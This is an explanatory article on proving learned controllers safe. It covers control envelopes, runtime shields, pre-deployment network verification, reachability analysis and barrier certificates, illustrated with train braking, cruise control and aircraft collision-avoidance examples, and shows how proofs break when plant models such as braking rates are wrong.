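# Safety guarantees for learned controllers, the models they depend on, and whether those models must be interpretable

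## What does it mean to call a learned controller safe?

In engineering, a controller is the component that reads the state of a system and chooses the next action. A thermostat is a simple example. A learned controller does the same job, but its behaviour comes from training instead of rules an engineer wrote. It is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers that a training procedure tunes until the outputs are good. Because a wrong action can injure or kill, researchers look for mathematical proofs that a controller will never cause a given kind of accident. Such a proof usually concerns a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings. Judging how far the proof applies to a real road or railway line is a separate and harder problem.

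Robotics is an especially prominent application of learned controllers, according to the tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026). Its examples include racing drones, four-legged robots and off-road driving. Outside robotics, it lists power electronics, industrial processes and the tapering of a patient's medication. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) adds power systems and the magnetic control of plasma. Much of this is still research. For one family of methods, in which a network imitates a slower optimising controller, Schoellig and colleagues count only a few hardware applications, one of them on production-grade electronics for cars. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) names autonomous vehicles, robotics, medical decisions and energy systems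 as the fields where safety matters most.

### The control loop

A freight train, for example, must stop before the end of its movement authority, a fixed point on the track beyond which it may hit another train. Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer designed controllers for this task in *Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model*. Their controllers are not learned, which makes the parts of a safety claim easier to see.

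The state is the train's position, its speed and how far the air brakes have built up. The action is a throttle or brake setting. The plant is the physical system under control plus whatever in its surroundings affects safety, which here means the train and the track with its slopes and curves. The controller reads the state and picks an action, the train moves under that action, and the cycle repeats. In each cycle the controller computes an upper bound on how far the train would travel if it accelerated until the next cycle and then braked to a halt. If more track than that remains before the end point, any throttle setting within the train's limits is acceptable. Otherwise the controller brakes. Overshooting the end point is a safety violation, but stopping short of it is only inefficient.

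The delay between cycles matters a good deal. Kabra and colleagues put the reaction time at about one second, but train controllers often keep a decision in force for ten seconds, during which a train moving at 20 metres per second covers 200 metres.

Schoellig and colleagues write the loop in two lines:

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad u_k = \pi(x_k)$$

Here $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ is the action, and $w_k$ stands for disturbances such as wind. The function $f$ is the plant and $\pi$ is the controller, which the machine-learning literature calls a policy.

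Learning replaces a hand-designed $\pi$ with a trained one. An engineer who designs $\pi$ by hand usually starts from some understanding of $f$, so each threshold has a reason behind it. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train a controller, a program tries out actions (mostly in a simulator), collects a numerical reward for each result, and adjusts the network to raise the expected total reward. In the version that Schoellig and colleagues call model-free, nobody has to write down $f$. Their overview of methods lists the guarantees that each one yields, and the entry for model-free reinforcement learning is "none intrinsic".

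One reason is that training visits finitely many states. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* notes that the samples are finite and discrete, yet stability, the property of settling back to a desired state, has to hold over a whole continuous region. The same is true of safety. In an interview with Creighton (2018, *How to Create AI That Can Safely Navigate Our World*), André Platzer, a computer scientist whose group builds proof software for such systems, described a tension between the simplicity that makes a system predictable and the flexibility that people want from AI.

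A learned controller does not change the plant it controls. A train has the same weight and braking behavior whether a network or a hand-written rule sets the throttle, so engineers still need to know everything about the train that they needed to know before.

### Safety properties, averages and tests

The modern vocabulary goes back to *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977), which concerns computer programs that run side by side. It distinguishes two kinds of property one might prove about them. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. "The train never passes the end of its movement authority" is a safety property, and "the train eventually reaches the station" is a liveness property. A train that never leaves the depot satisfies the safety property without ever reaching the station. Safety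 in this sense is narrow because it covers only the bad states that someone has written down.

Safety also differs from good average performance, which is what reinforcement learning optimises. A controller that stops a train smoothly 9,999 times and overshoots once has an excellent average score, but it violates the safety property of never overshooting. A larger penalty makes overshooting rarer but doesn't rule it out. Some researchers instead keep the expected total cost of violations within a fixed limit. Schoellig and colleagues describe this as trading strict guarantees for probabilistic or average ones.

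Passed tests also fall short because they can't cover every case. Lamport observed that parallel programs can interleave their steps in too many ways to test exhaustively. Exhaustive testing is even less feasible for a train, since speed, position and slope vary continuously. Kabra and colleagues therefore object that simulation can show safety only in a limited number of cases. Tests are still evidence, and enough of them can bound how often failures occur under conditions like those of the tests. That bound is a statistical guarantee, not a proof that the system can't reach the bad state.

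Driverless taxis show how much about safety can remain unsettled after deployment. In November 2026 the US road-safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school-bus violations (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo had already issued a software recall in 2025, and the query concerns whether that recall worked (Chen, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, 2026). The company also recalled thousands of cars after some drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). A proof would not necessarily have prevented these failures, since a proof about school buses, for example, needs a mathematical description of school buses and of how reliably the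 car recognises one.

### Invariants and models

Suppose a freight train is 50 metres from its end point and moving at 30 metres per second. It has not yet violated any constraint, but it will overshoot because no freight train can stop in 50 metres from that speed. Checking that the current state is acceptable therefore does not establish safety. As Schoellig and colleagues point out more generally, some states satisfy every constraint and still lead unavoidably to a violation.

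A proof needs an invariant, a condition on the state that, once true, stays true under every step of the controlled system. For the train, a candidate is "the remaining track is longer than the distance needed to stop". Lamport's method establishes an invariant by showing that the condition holds at the start and that any step from a state where it holds leads to another state where it holds. It follows by induction that the condition holds forever, and nobody has to enumerate the possible journeys. If the condition also rules out the bad state, this proves the safety property.

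The key words are "any single step", because knowing where a step leads requires knowing how the train moves. A dynamical model describes this mathematically, giving the change in the plant's state over time under given actions. For the train, the model is a set of equations in which position changes at a rate equal to the speed, and speed changes according to the combined force of engine, brakes, slope, curves and drag.

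In such a model, the train moves continuously, but the controller makes decisions at separate moments. A system that combines continuous motion with discrete events is called a hybrid system. The standard small example, from Platzer (2019), *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, is a bouncing ball. In the air it follows the equations of gravity, and at the ground its velocity changes sign instantly, perhaps with some loss of speed. A real ball squashes and springs back over a very short time, but Platzer deliberately leaves this out because the ball is much easier to understand without it. Every dynamical model involves choices like this, and most are harmless.

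### The general form of a guarantee

Platzer writes a safety guarantee as $P \rightarrow [\alpha]Q$, where $P$ is the start condition, $\alpha$ is the hybrid system that combines the controller and the plant model, and $Q$ is the condition that the state is not bad. This means that if the start condition holds and the plant obeys the model, the system never reaches a bad state. A guarantee of this form is model-relative.

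*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) includes a toy example simple enough to check by hand. A car moves along a line and must keep its position $p$ above zero, as if there were a wall there. The controller sets the velocity $v$ directly, at least once every $T$ seconds, and may choose any velocity for which $p + Tv > 0$. With $p = 10$ metres and $T = 2$ seconds, that permits anything above −5 metres per second. The invariant is $p > 0$ (with $T$ positive). It holds at the start, and the rule keeps it true until the controller next sets the velocity, when the same argument applies again. So the car never touches the wall, however long the trip.

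A neural network fits this scheme. To call it safe, we must show that, for every positive $p$, the network chooses a $v$ that satisfies $p + Tv > 0$, without needing to understand how the network chooses $v$.

If the software hangs and the controller's next turn comes after three seconds instead of two, a car moving at the permitted velocity of −4 metres per second from 10 metres away ends up 2 metres behind the wall. The proof is still correct, but it assumed that the controller would act at least every two seconds, and that assumption no longer holds.

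People are not very good at listing every assumption that belongs in the "if". Platzer illustrates this with the obvious-sounding claim that a ball starting at height $H$ never rises above $H$. The claim is false as stated because someone might throw the ball instead of dropping it, and nothing in the claim makes gravity pull downwards or stops the ground from returning the ball faster than it arrived. Platzer's corrected version adds that the ball starts at rest, that gravity is positive, and (to keep the algebra short) that the bounce loses no speed. Trying to prove the claim exposes the missing assumptions, which makes proof useful even before anyone builds the machine.

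Safety claims for train controllers depend on a longer list of assumptions, and more is at stake if one is wrong. Platzer and Quesel, who analysed the European train control system, stress that it is safe only if outside parameters meet certain conditions, for example that each train's own brakes can stop it within the distance to the train ahead. Kabra and colleagues state that their result is relative to their equations of motion. They also point out that earlier proofs left out at least two of slope, curvature, drag and the slow build-up of air brakes, and that neglecting slope or brake build-up can make a controller with a valid safety proof cause collisions. The US rail regulator is similarly cautious about its braking models. The Federal Railroad Administration's *PTC Technical Bulletin PTC 14 03* (2020), which concerns systems that brake trains automatically, requires full field testing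 if model and field results differ by more than 15 percent or if even one train passes its stop target, at any speed.

### What might be interpretable

Researchers often ask for "interpretable" AI in safety-critical settings, but the word can mean different things. It can mean that the plant model is readable (for instance, as equations or a short program), that the controller is readable, or that someone explains an opaque controller afterwards.

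*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) covers more than 250 papers. One group of methods produces a readable description of the environment, covering the information available, the possible actions and how the surroundings respond. A larger group focuses on the controller. Saulières counts 54 works that learn a readable controller directly, as rules, a decision tree or an equation, and 34 that fit a readable approximation to an opaque controller.

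Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a stand-in used to explain a model must be wrong somewhere, since otherwise one could discard the original and keep the stand-in. Rudin has courts and hospitals in mind, but the argument is stronger for safety properties, because a stand-in that matches the network 90 percent of the time may be wrong in the one state where the train overshoots. A stand-in can still help an engineer find a bug, but it can't be used to prove anything about the network unless someone also bounds the disagreement between the two.

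Rudin also separates understanding how a model works from understanding how the world works. In control, this is the distinction between the controller and the plant. The rule "brake when less than 800 metres remain" is easy to read, but whether it is safe depends on the train's brakes. A train travelling at 30 metres per second needs 450 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by one metre per second every second. If they manage only half of that, it needs 900 metres and overshoots. Reading the rule is enough to know when the controller will brake, but predicting whether the train will stop in time also requires a model of the plant.

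This leaves two questions. The first is whether engineers can ever remove the "if", by learning from data alone or by watching the plant as it runs, or can only make it weaker and easier to check. Platzer told Creighton he hoped for systems that recover when their model turns out to be wrong, such as a car whose model shows another car speeding up when it is slowing down. But to recover by switching to a better model, the car would still need to have that model available.

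The other question is whether a person must be able to read the model. The proof itself does not obviously require this, because a computer can check a proof about equations that no human has understood. But a person still has to decide which bad states to list and notice unstated assumptions, such as that the ball starts at rest.

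## How is a learned controller proved safe against a model?

For the toy car near a wall, proving a neural network safe meant showing that its output always satisfies one short inequality. Real plants need a longer inequality that is harder to justify, but engineers can divide the work in the same way. They first use a model of the plant to prove that a set of actions, called a control envelope, is safe in each state. Then they check separately that the network only picks actions from the envelope. The envelope proof covers the physics, so they can retrain the network without redoing that proof.

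### A train written as a program

Platzer's notation $P \rightarrow [\alpha]Q$ belongs to differential dynamic logic, or dL, a logic for proving properties of hybrid systems. The $\alpha$ in the brackets is a hybrid program, which looks like ordinary computer code except that a differential equation can appear as one of its commands. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, illustrate it with a stripped-down train that has no slope, drag or brake delay and can only brake or accelerate. Their safety claim is

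$$\text{Init} \rightarrow [(\text{Ctrl};\ \text{Plant})^*]\ \text{Safe}$$

Safe is the condition $x \le e$, meaning that the train's position $x$ has not passed the end $e$ of its movement authority. The semicolon means "and then", and the star means any number of repetitions. So if the train starts in a state that satisfies Init, it will not have passed $e$ after any number of rounds of control and motion. The two programs inside the brackets are

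$$\text{Ctrl} \equiv (a := -B)\ \cup\ \Big(?\Big(x + vT + \tfrac{AT^2}{2} + \tfrac{(v+AT)^2}{2B} \le e\Big);\ a := A\Big)$$

$$\text{Plant} \equiv t := 0;\ \{x' = v,\ v' = a,\ t' = 1\ \ \&\ \ t \le T \wedge v \ge 0\}$$

In Ctrl, the symbol $\cup$ marks a choice that the program leaves open. The train may brake at rate $B$ or accelerate at rate $A$, and the proof has to cover both. The question mark marks a test, and runs that fail it are discarded. So the train can always brake, but it can accelerate only when the long inequality holds. Ctrl is the control envelope. When both options are open, a learned controller can choose between them to optimise for speed, energy or comfort.

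Plant is the dynamical model. Position changes at the speed $v$, speed changes at the rate $a$ that the controller chose, and a clock $t$ tracks elapsed time. The conditions after the & let the motion continue for at most $T$ seconds before the controller acts again, and only while the train isn't rolling backwards. The motion may stop earlier, so the claim covers the middle of a cycle as well as its end. Like the equations, these conditions are assumptions about the world.

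### The braking formula

The long inequality follows from basic mechanics. A train at speed $v$ that brakes at rate $B$ travels $v^2/2B$ before it stops. If it first accelerates at rate $A$ for a whole cycle of length $T$, it covers $vT + AT^2/2$ and reaches speed $v + AT$, so it needs another $(v+AT)^2/2B$ to stop.

For example, suppose a train is travelling at 20 metres per second with a control cycle of 1 second. It accelerates at 1 m/s² and is assumed to brake at 2 m/s². During one cycle of acceleration, it covers 20.5 metres and reaches 21 metres per second. Stopping from that speed takes $21^2/4 = 110.25$ metres, so the train may accelerate only if at least 130.75 metres of track remain. With exactly that much, it can accelerate for one cycle and must then brake in every cycle until it stops at the end point.

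With 130 metres left it has to brake at once, even though it could stop from 20 metres per second in 100 metres. The formula adds another 30.75 metres because choosing to accelerate commits the controller to a full second of acceleration. This margin grows quickly with the length of the cycle. If the controller held each decision for ten seconds, the formula would give a total of 475 metres.

To prove that the rule works for unlimited time, Feng and colleagues use the invariant

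$$x + \frac{v^2}{2B} \le e$$

which is the earlier condition that enough track remains to stop. It holds at the start because Init includes it, and it implies Safe because $v^2/2B$ is never negative. What remains is to show that one round of Ctrl and Plant preserves it.

This takes some algebra. Suppose the train brakes for $t$ seconds. Its position grows by $vt - Bt^2/2$, and its stopping distance becomes

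$$\frac{(v-Bt)^2}{2B} = \frac{v^2}{2B} - vt + \frac{Bt^2}{2}$$

which is smaller by exactly the same amount, so the left side of the invariant doesn't change at all. Suppose instead that it accelerates. Now the left side grows with time and is largest at $t = T$, where it equals the expression in the test. The controller has already checked that this expression is at most $e$, so the invariant survives.

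By induction, the invariant holds after any number of rounds, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the length of the trip. Engineers can carry out such a proof in KeYmaera X, a program that checks each step. The proof keeps $A$, $B$ and $T$ as symbols, so it covers all positive values of them, and engineers can substitute specific values, such as 2 m/s², afterwards. The proof uses the plant model's differential equations only in the step showing that each round preserves the invariant.

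### From the envelope to a formula about the network

A network's code is nothing like the two-line program Ctrl, so engineers need some way to compare them. A method called ModelPlex provides it by turning the proved envelope into a formula of ordinary arithmetic. The formula relates the values before a control decision to the values after it, which carry a plus sign. For the train, it comes to

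$$x^+ = x\ \wedge\ v^+ = v\ \wedge\ \Big(a^+ = -B\ \vee\ \Big(a^+ = A \wedge x + vT + \tfrac{AT^2}{2} + \tfrac{(v+AT)^2}{2B} \le e\Big)\Big)$$

If the numbers satisfy the formula, the envelope contains the action and the safety proof applies. The first two conditions only require that the controller not change the position or speed directly, since software can't move a train by overwriting a variable. For a train travelling at 20 metres per second with 130 metres remaining, the formula is false if the controller proposes accelerating at 1 m/s² and true if it proposes braking at 2 m/s².

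The formula no longer contains a differential equation, so a computer can evaluate it with a few multiplications. It still depends on the model through the constants $A$, $B$ and $T$ and the form of the inequality.

An action can make the formula false without being dangerous. An acceleration of 0.5 m/s² fails the check even with ten kilometres of clear track, because this envelope allows only two options. Feng and colleagues also give an envelope that admits any commanded acceleration between $-B$ and $A$, with a matching inequality. Wide envelopes are better for learning, but somebody has to find and prove them.

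### Enforcing the envelope at run time

The most direct use of the formula is as a monitor. The controller proposes an action, the monitor evaluates the formula, and if it is false, a fallback such as full braking takes over. Prebet and colleagues describe a pipeline called VeriPhy that generates verified code for this arrangement, including arithmetic that is provably correct on a real processor. The controller can be a black box. But the arrangement is wasteful for neural networks, which often return a probability for each possible action. If the most probable action is unsafe, the fallback ignores what the network learned about the alternatives.

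Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, remove the unsafe actions before the learner chooses. Their method, Justified Speculative Control, is a shield. In each cycle it evaluates the formula for every available action, discards the failures and lets the learner pick from the rest. It does this during training too, when a reinforcement learner would otherwise find out about crashes by having them. (A second check, the model monitor, compares the observed motion with the plant equations, and the shield lifts its restrictions if they disagree.)

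Fulton and Platzer proved that every state the learner visits is safe if the environment is accurately modelled, meaning that whenever the learner takes an action from the envelope, the next state is one that the plant model permits. The plant model is therefore used both in the proof of the envelope and in the condition that the environment must meet.

They tested the method on a simulated adaptive cruise control, in which one car follows another and can brake, accelerate or hold its relative speed. The learner used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated future reward for each action in each state. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policies from 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable. The ordinary learner crashed from 10,492 of these states, and the shielded learner crashed from none.

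The theorem predicts the shielded car's zero crashes, but the car fell so far behind that it lost the lead car from 12,375 of the starting states. It followed properly from only 473, compared with 72 for the ordinary learner. The ordinary learner is a weak baseline because it has hardly learned the task and still crashes from four in five starting states. Dropping back until there is nothing to hit satisfies the safety property, as never leaving the depot did for the train.

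Engineers must also design a fixed shield for the worst case of anything they don't know. Feng and colleagues have built adaptive shields that allow more actions as measurements come in.

### Checking the network before deployment

A shield has to run for as long as the controller does, and some systems have no obvious fallback. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, moved the check to before deployment. Their method, VerSAILLE, takes the same ModelPlex formula and requires the network to satisfy it in every state inside the invariant. Writing $g$ for the network, the condition is

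$$\text{for every state } s:\quad \text{Inv}(s) \rightarrow \text{Monitor}(s, g(s))$$

A verification program searches for a counterexample, a state that satisfies the invariant but in which the network's action fails the formula. If none exists, the envelope's guarantee applies to the network for unlimited time, because every action the network picks provably keeps the system inside the invariant. The program doesn't analyze the plant, because the proof of the envelope already used the model.

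The search for a counterexample is hard because braking formulas contain squares, whereas most network verifiers accept only linear inequalities. Teuber and colleagues' tool, NCubeV, exploits a property of networks made of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network divides the state space into regions and is a linear function within each one. NCubeV replaces the curved boundaries in the query with straight segments and passes the pieces to an existing linear verifier, which returns regions that might contain a counterexample. An exact solver then checks each region and can dismiss false alarms caused by the straight segments. Because the network is linear in each region, the solver only has to handle a few state variables instead of every unit in the network.

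Their cruise-control network had four layers of 64 units. NCubeV found that about 3 percent of the network's inputs led to unsafe actions, and simulations starting from those regions produced crashes. The team then trained the network further, starting about 13 percent of the runs in those regions. After two rounds of this training, NCubeV proved in about two minutes that the network was safe for trips of any length, except in a small set of states where the cars are almost touching, which an emergency brake can handle. None of six general-purpose solvers could answer the same query within 12 hours.

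The larger case study concerned networks that advise pilots on how to avoid another aircraft. They came from work on ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US aviation regulator is developing. Each network has 270 units, and the advice already in force determines which one is used. Teuber and colleagues reused a dL envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had already proved for this problem. They checked eight networks against intruders in level flight. Two were safe, and each proof took roughly 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions each, and mapping these regions took about 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network. In one counterexample, the pilot is already following advice to climb when the network advises a descent instead. Six seconds later, the two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

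The two positive results do not extend to intruders that are climbing or descending. A partial search of those cases found counterexamples for both networks as well.

Their third case is the best argument for proof over testing. They trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind, and it completed an evaluation of 30,000 time steps without a crash. NCubeV then found potentially unsafe actions across large parts of the input space. The training simulator drew gusts uniformly at random, so dangerous sequences almost never came up. The plant model in the proof allowed any sequence of gusts within its limits, including the dangerous ones.

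Running time limits this approach because it can grow exponentially with the number of units. The largest network that Teuber and colleagues had verified had 270 units, which they consider the frontier for properties that must hold over a network's whole input range. VerSAILLE also requires expertise, because someone must first find and prove an envelope. Where an envelope exists, the query carries over to new settings fairly easily. Prebet and colleagues applied it to two highway-driving networks and found many counterexamples, along with inconsistencies between their model and the simulator.

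### Following sets of states forward

Engineers without an envelope can use reachability analysis, which resembles simulation but tracks a whole set of states at once. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop. The program starts from a box that contains all the initial states. It works out which actions the network might take anywhere in the box, then uses the plant equations to enclose every state the system could pass through before the next decision. The states possible at the end of the cycle form the next box. If no enclosure touches the unsafe set, the controller is safe for all the cycles computed.

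The program uses the plant model in every cycle, when it pushes each box through the equations. Each cycle also adds some error, because the new box has to be slightly too large to guarantee that it contains every real trajectory. This excess accumulates, and eventually the box may overlap the unsafe set even though no real trajectory does. The program then can't tell whether the controller is safe.

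An annual friendly competition tracks what such tools can do. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition, which included tests of four tools on 12 benchmarks. The table shows how long three of the tools took to produce a proof on some of the benchmarks.

| Task | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control: keep a safe distance | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
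| Double pendulum: stay within limits | 1 s | no answer | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor: reach a height and hold it | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | no answer |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | no answer |
| Robot navigation, training on sets | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking: limit the speed | 40 s | no answer | no result | no answer |

The guarantees cover short periods. The cruise-control task covers only five seconds of safe following, from a small set of starting states in which the following car's position varies by only one metre. No network in the competition has more than a thousand neurons. The set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach has become much faster on several of them.

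The two navigation rows are more encouraging. The networks have the same size and task, but the developers trained one on sets of states instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster. How hard a network is to verify therefore depends on both its size and its training, which engineers control.

The fourth tool, immrax, assumes the network reacts continuously instead of once per control cycle. On a pendulum task with a 0.05-second cycle, the other three tools proved that the pendulum reaches its target range in time. With the same physics and network but continuous reactions, the pendulum misses the target, and immrax correctly reported a violation.

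Teuber and colleagues compared NCubeV with four reachability tools on their own cruise-control network. Only one of the four proved anything. It took 711 seconds to show safety for a tenth of a second, starting from 0.009 percent of the states that NCubeV had covered. NCubeV did far better, but its developers had chosen the problem. They also wrote that reachability tools can't guarantee safety for unlimited time because they stop at a fixed horizon.

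Kresse and colleagues have since avoided this problem for one type of controller. Their program checks whether all the states reachable at one step already lie within the set reachable at the step before. If they do, further steps add no new states, and the program has found an invariant without anyone supplying it. Their controllers divide the state space into finitely many cells and take a single action in each, which makes the reachable sets much easier to track. When a proof fails, the program looks for an earlier moment at which a different action would have avoided the failure, and changes the action in the relevant cells. On cruise control it repaired and certified all five controllers for unlimited time. This took about 19 seconds on average when the program was given only the definition of a collision, and about 2 seconds when it was also given the states from which a collision is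 unavoidable. Alternating NCubeV with retraining took about 1,760 seconds on average, but on ordinary ReLU networks, so these times compare whole approaches and not just verifiers.

When this method fails to prove a controller safe, the controller may or may not be unsafe. One of Kresse and colleagues' car controllers showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 simulated runs, but the analysis couldn't certify it until the program had changed 39 cells. They say the suspect regions may reflect rare dangers that the simulations missed, or only that the boxes are too large.

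### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate also gives a guarantee for unlimited time, but it avoids following the system forward at all. It is a function $B(x)$ that assigns a number to each state (here $x$ is the whole state, and $B$ no longer stands for braking). Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, state the conditions for a system that moves according to $\dot{x} = f(x)$:

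$$B(x) > 0 \ \text{ for every unsafe state}$$

$$B(x) \le 0 \ \text{ for every initial state}$$

$$\nabla B(x) \cdot f(x) < 0 \ \text{ wherever } B(x) = 0$$

The left side of the last line is the Lie derivative, the rate at which $B$ changes as the system moves. The system starts where $B$ is zero or negative. To reach an unsafe state, it would have to cross the surface where $B$ is zero, but it never does because $B$ is always falling on that surface.

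If the network $\pi$ sets the toy car's velocity continuously, with the wall at position 0 and starting positions between 2 and 10 metres, then $B(p) = 1 - p$ is a candidate barrier function. It is positive at the wall and beyond, and negative at every starting position. It is zero only at $p = 1$, where its rate of change is $-\pi(1)$. The proof therefore only has to show that $\pi(1) > 0$, meaning that the network drives the car away from the wall when the car is one metre from it.

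Only the third condition depends on the plant model, through $f$. The first two concern which states people have labelled unsafe and initial. If a wind pushed the car towards the wall at up to half a metre per second, the first two conditions would not change, but $\pi(1)$ would have to exceed 0.5.

For realistic systems, $B$ is harder to guess, so researchers now train a second neural network to serve as $B$. Training on sample states yields only a candidate, so a verifier must then prove the three conditions for every state. If it finds a counterexample, training starts again. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, call verification the main computational bottleneck, one that worsens with the size of the network and the number of state variables. For networks of ReLU units, *Efficient Verification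 and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) reports that most of the computation goes into listing the linear regions into which the network divides the space, and comparatively little into checking the conditions on each region.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues try to eliminate the separate verification step. During training, they pass whole sets of states through the network and compute a penalty from the worst value that could occur in each set. The penalty covers all three conditions, and if it reaches zero, the conditions hold everywhere and training has produced a proof. The third condition is the hard one because the surface where $B$ is zero moves each time the network changes. In every round, they enclose this surface again by splitting the state space and discarding pieces that can't contain a zero of $B$.

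All of this takes $f$ as given, and for a learned controller $f$ has to include the controller. Including it has been difficult, and Teuber and colleagues noted in 2024 that comparable work on guarantees that hold for unlimited time had not handled networks of more than 30 units.

Vertovec and colleagues study a variant, the control barrier function, which leaves the controller open. They write the plant as $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ is the action, and look for a function $h$ that is negative in every unsafe state. Wherever $h$ is zero or positive, some available action must satisfy

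$$\nabla h(x) \cdot \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0$$

Here $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Far from danger $h$ may fall quickly, but it must fall more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it must not fall at all. For the toy car, setting $h(p) = p$ and $\alpha(h) = h/T$ turns the condition into $p + Tv \ge 0$, which is almost exactly the car's control envelope. A verified control barrier function can therefore supply a shield for another learned controller. In this case the computer finds the envelope, so no expert has to derive it, but both the search and the verification still require $f$ and $g$.

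## What becomes of the proof when the model is wrong?

The proof for the simplified train assumed brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second every second. Suppose the real brakes manage only 1.5. At 20 metres per second, with 130.75 metres of track left, the formula lets the train accelerate for one more second. The train covers 20.5 metres in that second, reaches 21 metres per second, and then needs $21^2/3 = 147$ metres to stop instead of 110.25. It travels 167.5 metres in total, passing the end point at 10.5 metres per second and stopping 36.75 metres beyond it.

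The proof contains no mistake. It concerns trains that brake at rate $B$, and this train doesn't. The invariant was $x + v^2/2B \le e$, and when a train brakes at a true rate $b$, the left side changes at the rate

$$v\left(1 - \frac{b}{B}\right)$$

If $b = B$, this is zero, as the proof requires. With $b = 1.5$ and $B = 2$, the left side grows by a quarter of a metre for every metre travelled. Over 147 metres of braking, it grows by 36.75 metres, which equals the overshoot. A shield built from the proof would not prevent the overshoot, because its formula uses the assumed braking rate.

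A model monitor, which compares the observed motion with the equations, would detect the problem soon after the train began to brake. But a train with these brakes needs 133.3 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so with 130.75 metres left it would overshoot even if it braked at once. The monitor would have helped only if the train had braked earlier in the trip and its brakes had already been weak then.

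Errors in the other direction do not reduce safety. If the brakes deliver 2.5 m/s², the train stops about 22 metres short. Engineers therefore tend to assume pessimistic values, but it is hard to know how pessimistic to be, because every extra metre of margin slows the train and makes the line less useful.

A model can be wrong about more than brake strength. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2019) lists three assumptions behind proofs of this kind: the system knows the relevant state of the world, the model covers whatever other agents might do, and the equations of motion are accurate enough. Such proofs also assume that actuators, such as brakes and motors, carry out the commands they receive, and that the deployed software computes what the verified software would. Engineers have seen each of these five assumptions fail.

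### Motion and actuators

Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, studied what happens when a vehicle changes and its shield doesn't. Their simulated vehicle drives to a goal among ten round obstacles. A neural network proposes a force and a turning rate, and the shield makes the smallest correction that keeps the distance to each obstacle above the braking distance

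$$\frac{m\,v^2}{2F_b}$$

where $m$ is the mass, $v$ the speed towards the obstacle and $F_b$ the maximum braking force. This is the train's $v^2/2B$ again, with $B = F_b/m$.

Researchers trained five controllers with a mass of 1 and a braking force of 2. They then varied the mass from 0.4 to 1.6 and the maximum braking and accelerating forces from 0.5 to 3.5, and ran each controller 100 times per setting. At a braking force of 0.5, the vehicle needs four times the distance that the original shield reserves. Collisions occurred mainly with weak brakes or a heavy vehicle. When the researchers updated the shield's parameters to the new values, there were no collisions at any setting.

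Correcting a few numbers in the shield was enough to restore safety. The updated shield intervened more often when the brakes were weak. With strong brakes, the controller had more freedom because the braking distance was shorter, and it reached the goal more often. Training the networks further helped when the vehicle could accelerate harder, but made little difference in most other settings.

This is a favourable case, because the program read the new mass and forces directly from a simulator without noise. The experiment shows that a known change can be passed on to the shield, but on a real vehicle somebody first has to discover that the brakes have worn. Counting the shield's interventions is not a reliable way to do this, because a lighter vehicle or stronger acceleration led to more interventions with similar or better results. A shield could instead allow for a range of brake strengths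 from the start, but Stolz and colleagues point out that a range wide enough to cover large changes would make it too cautious.

Wear tends to be gradual, but on a railway the achievable braking rate can change within a few hundred metres. Such a change contributed to an accident at Talerddig in Wales on 21 October 2024. A passenger train failed to stop in a passing loop, continued for about 1,080 metres beyond its stopping point and hit an oncoming train, killing one passenger. A person was driving, but the signalling system also supervised the train's speed and applied the brakes automatically. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch published its findings in *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig, Powys* (2026).

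Full braking normally slows this type of train at about 0.88 m/s². In the loop, the train slowed at only 0.29 to 0.39 m/s², which makes the stopping distance roughly two to three times as long. The investigators found no defect in the brakes. The wheels were sliding because the rails offered little grip, though such low grip is common in that area in October. Beyond the loop, the grip was exceptionally low and the track ran steeply downhill, so the train didn't slow at all even with its brakes on.

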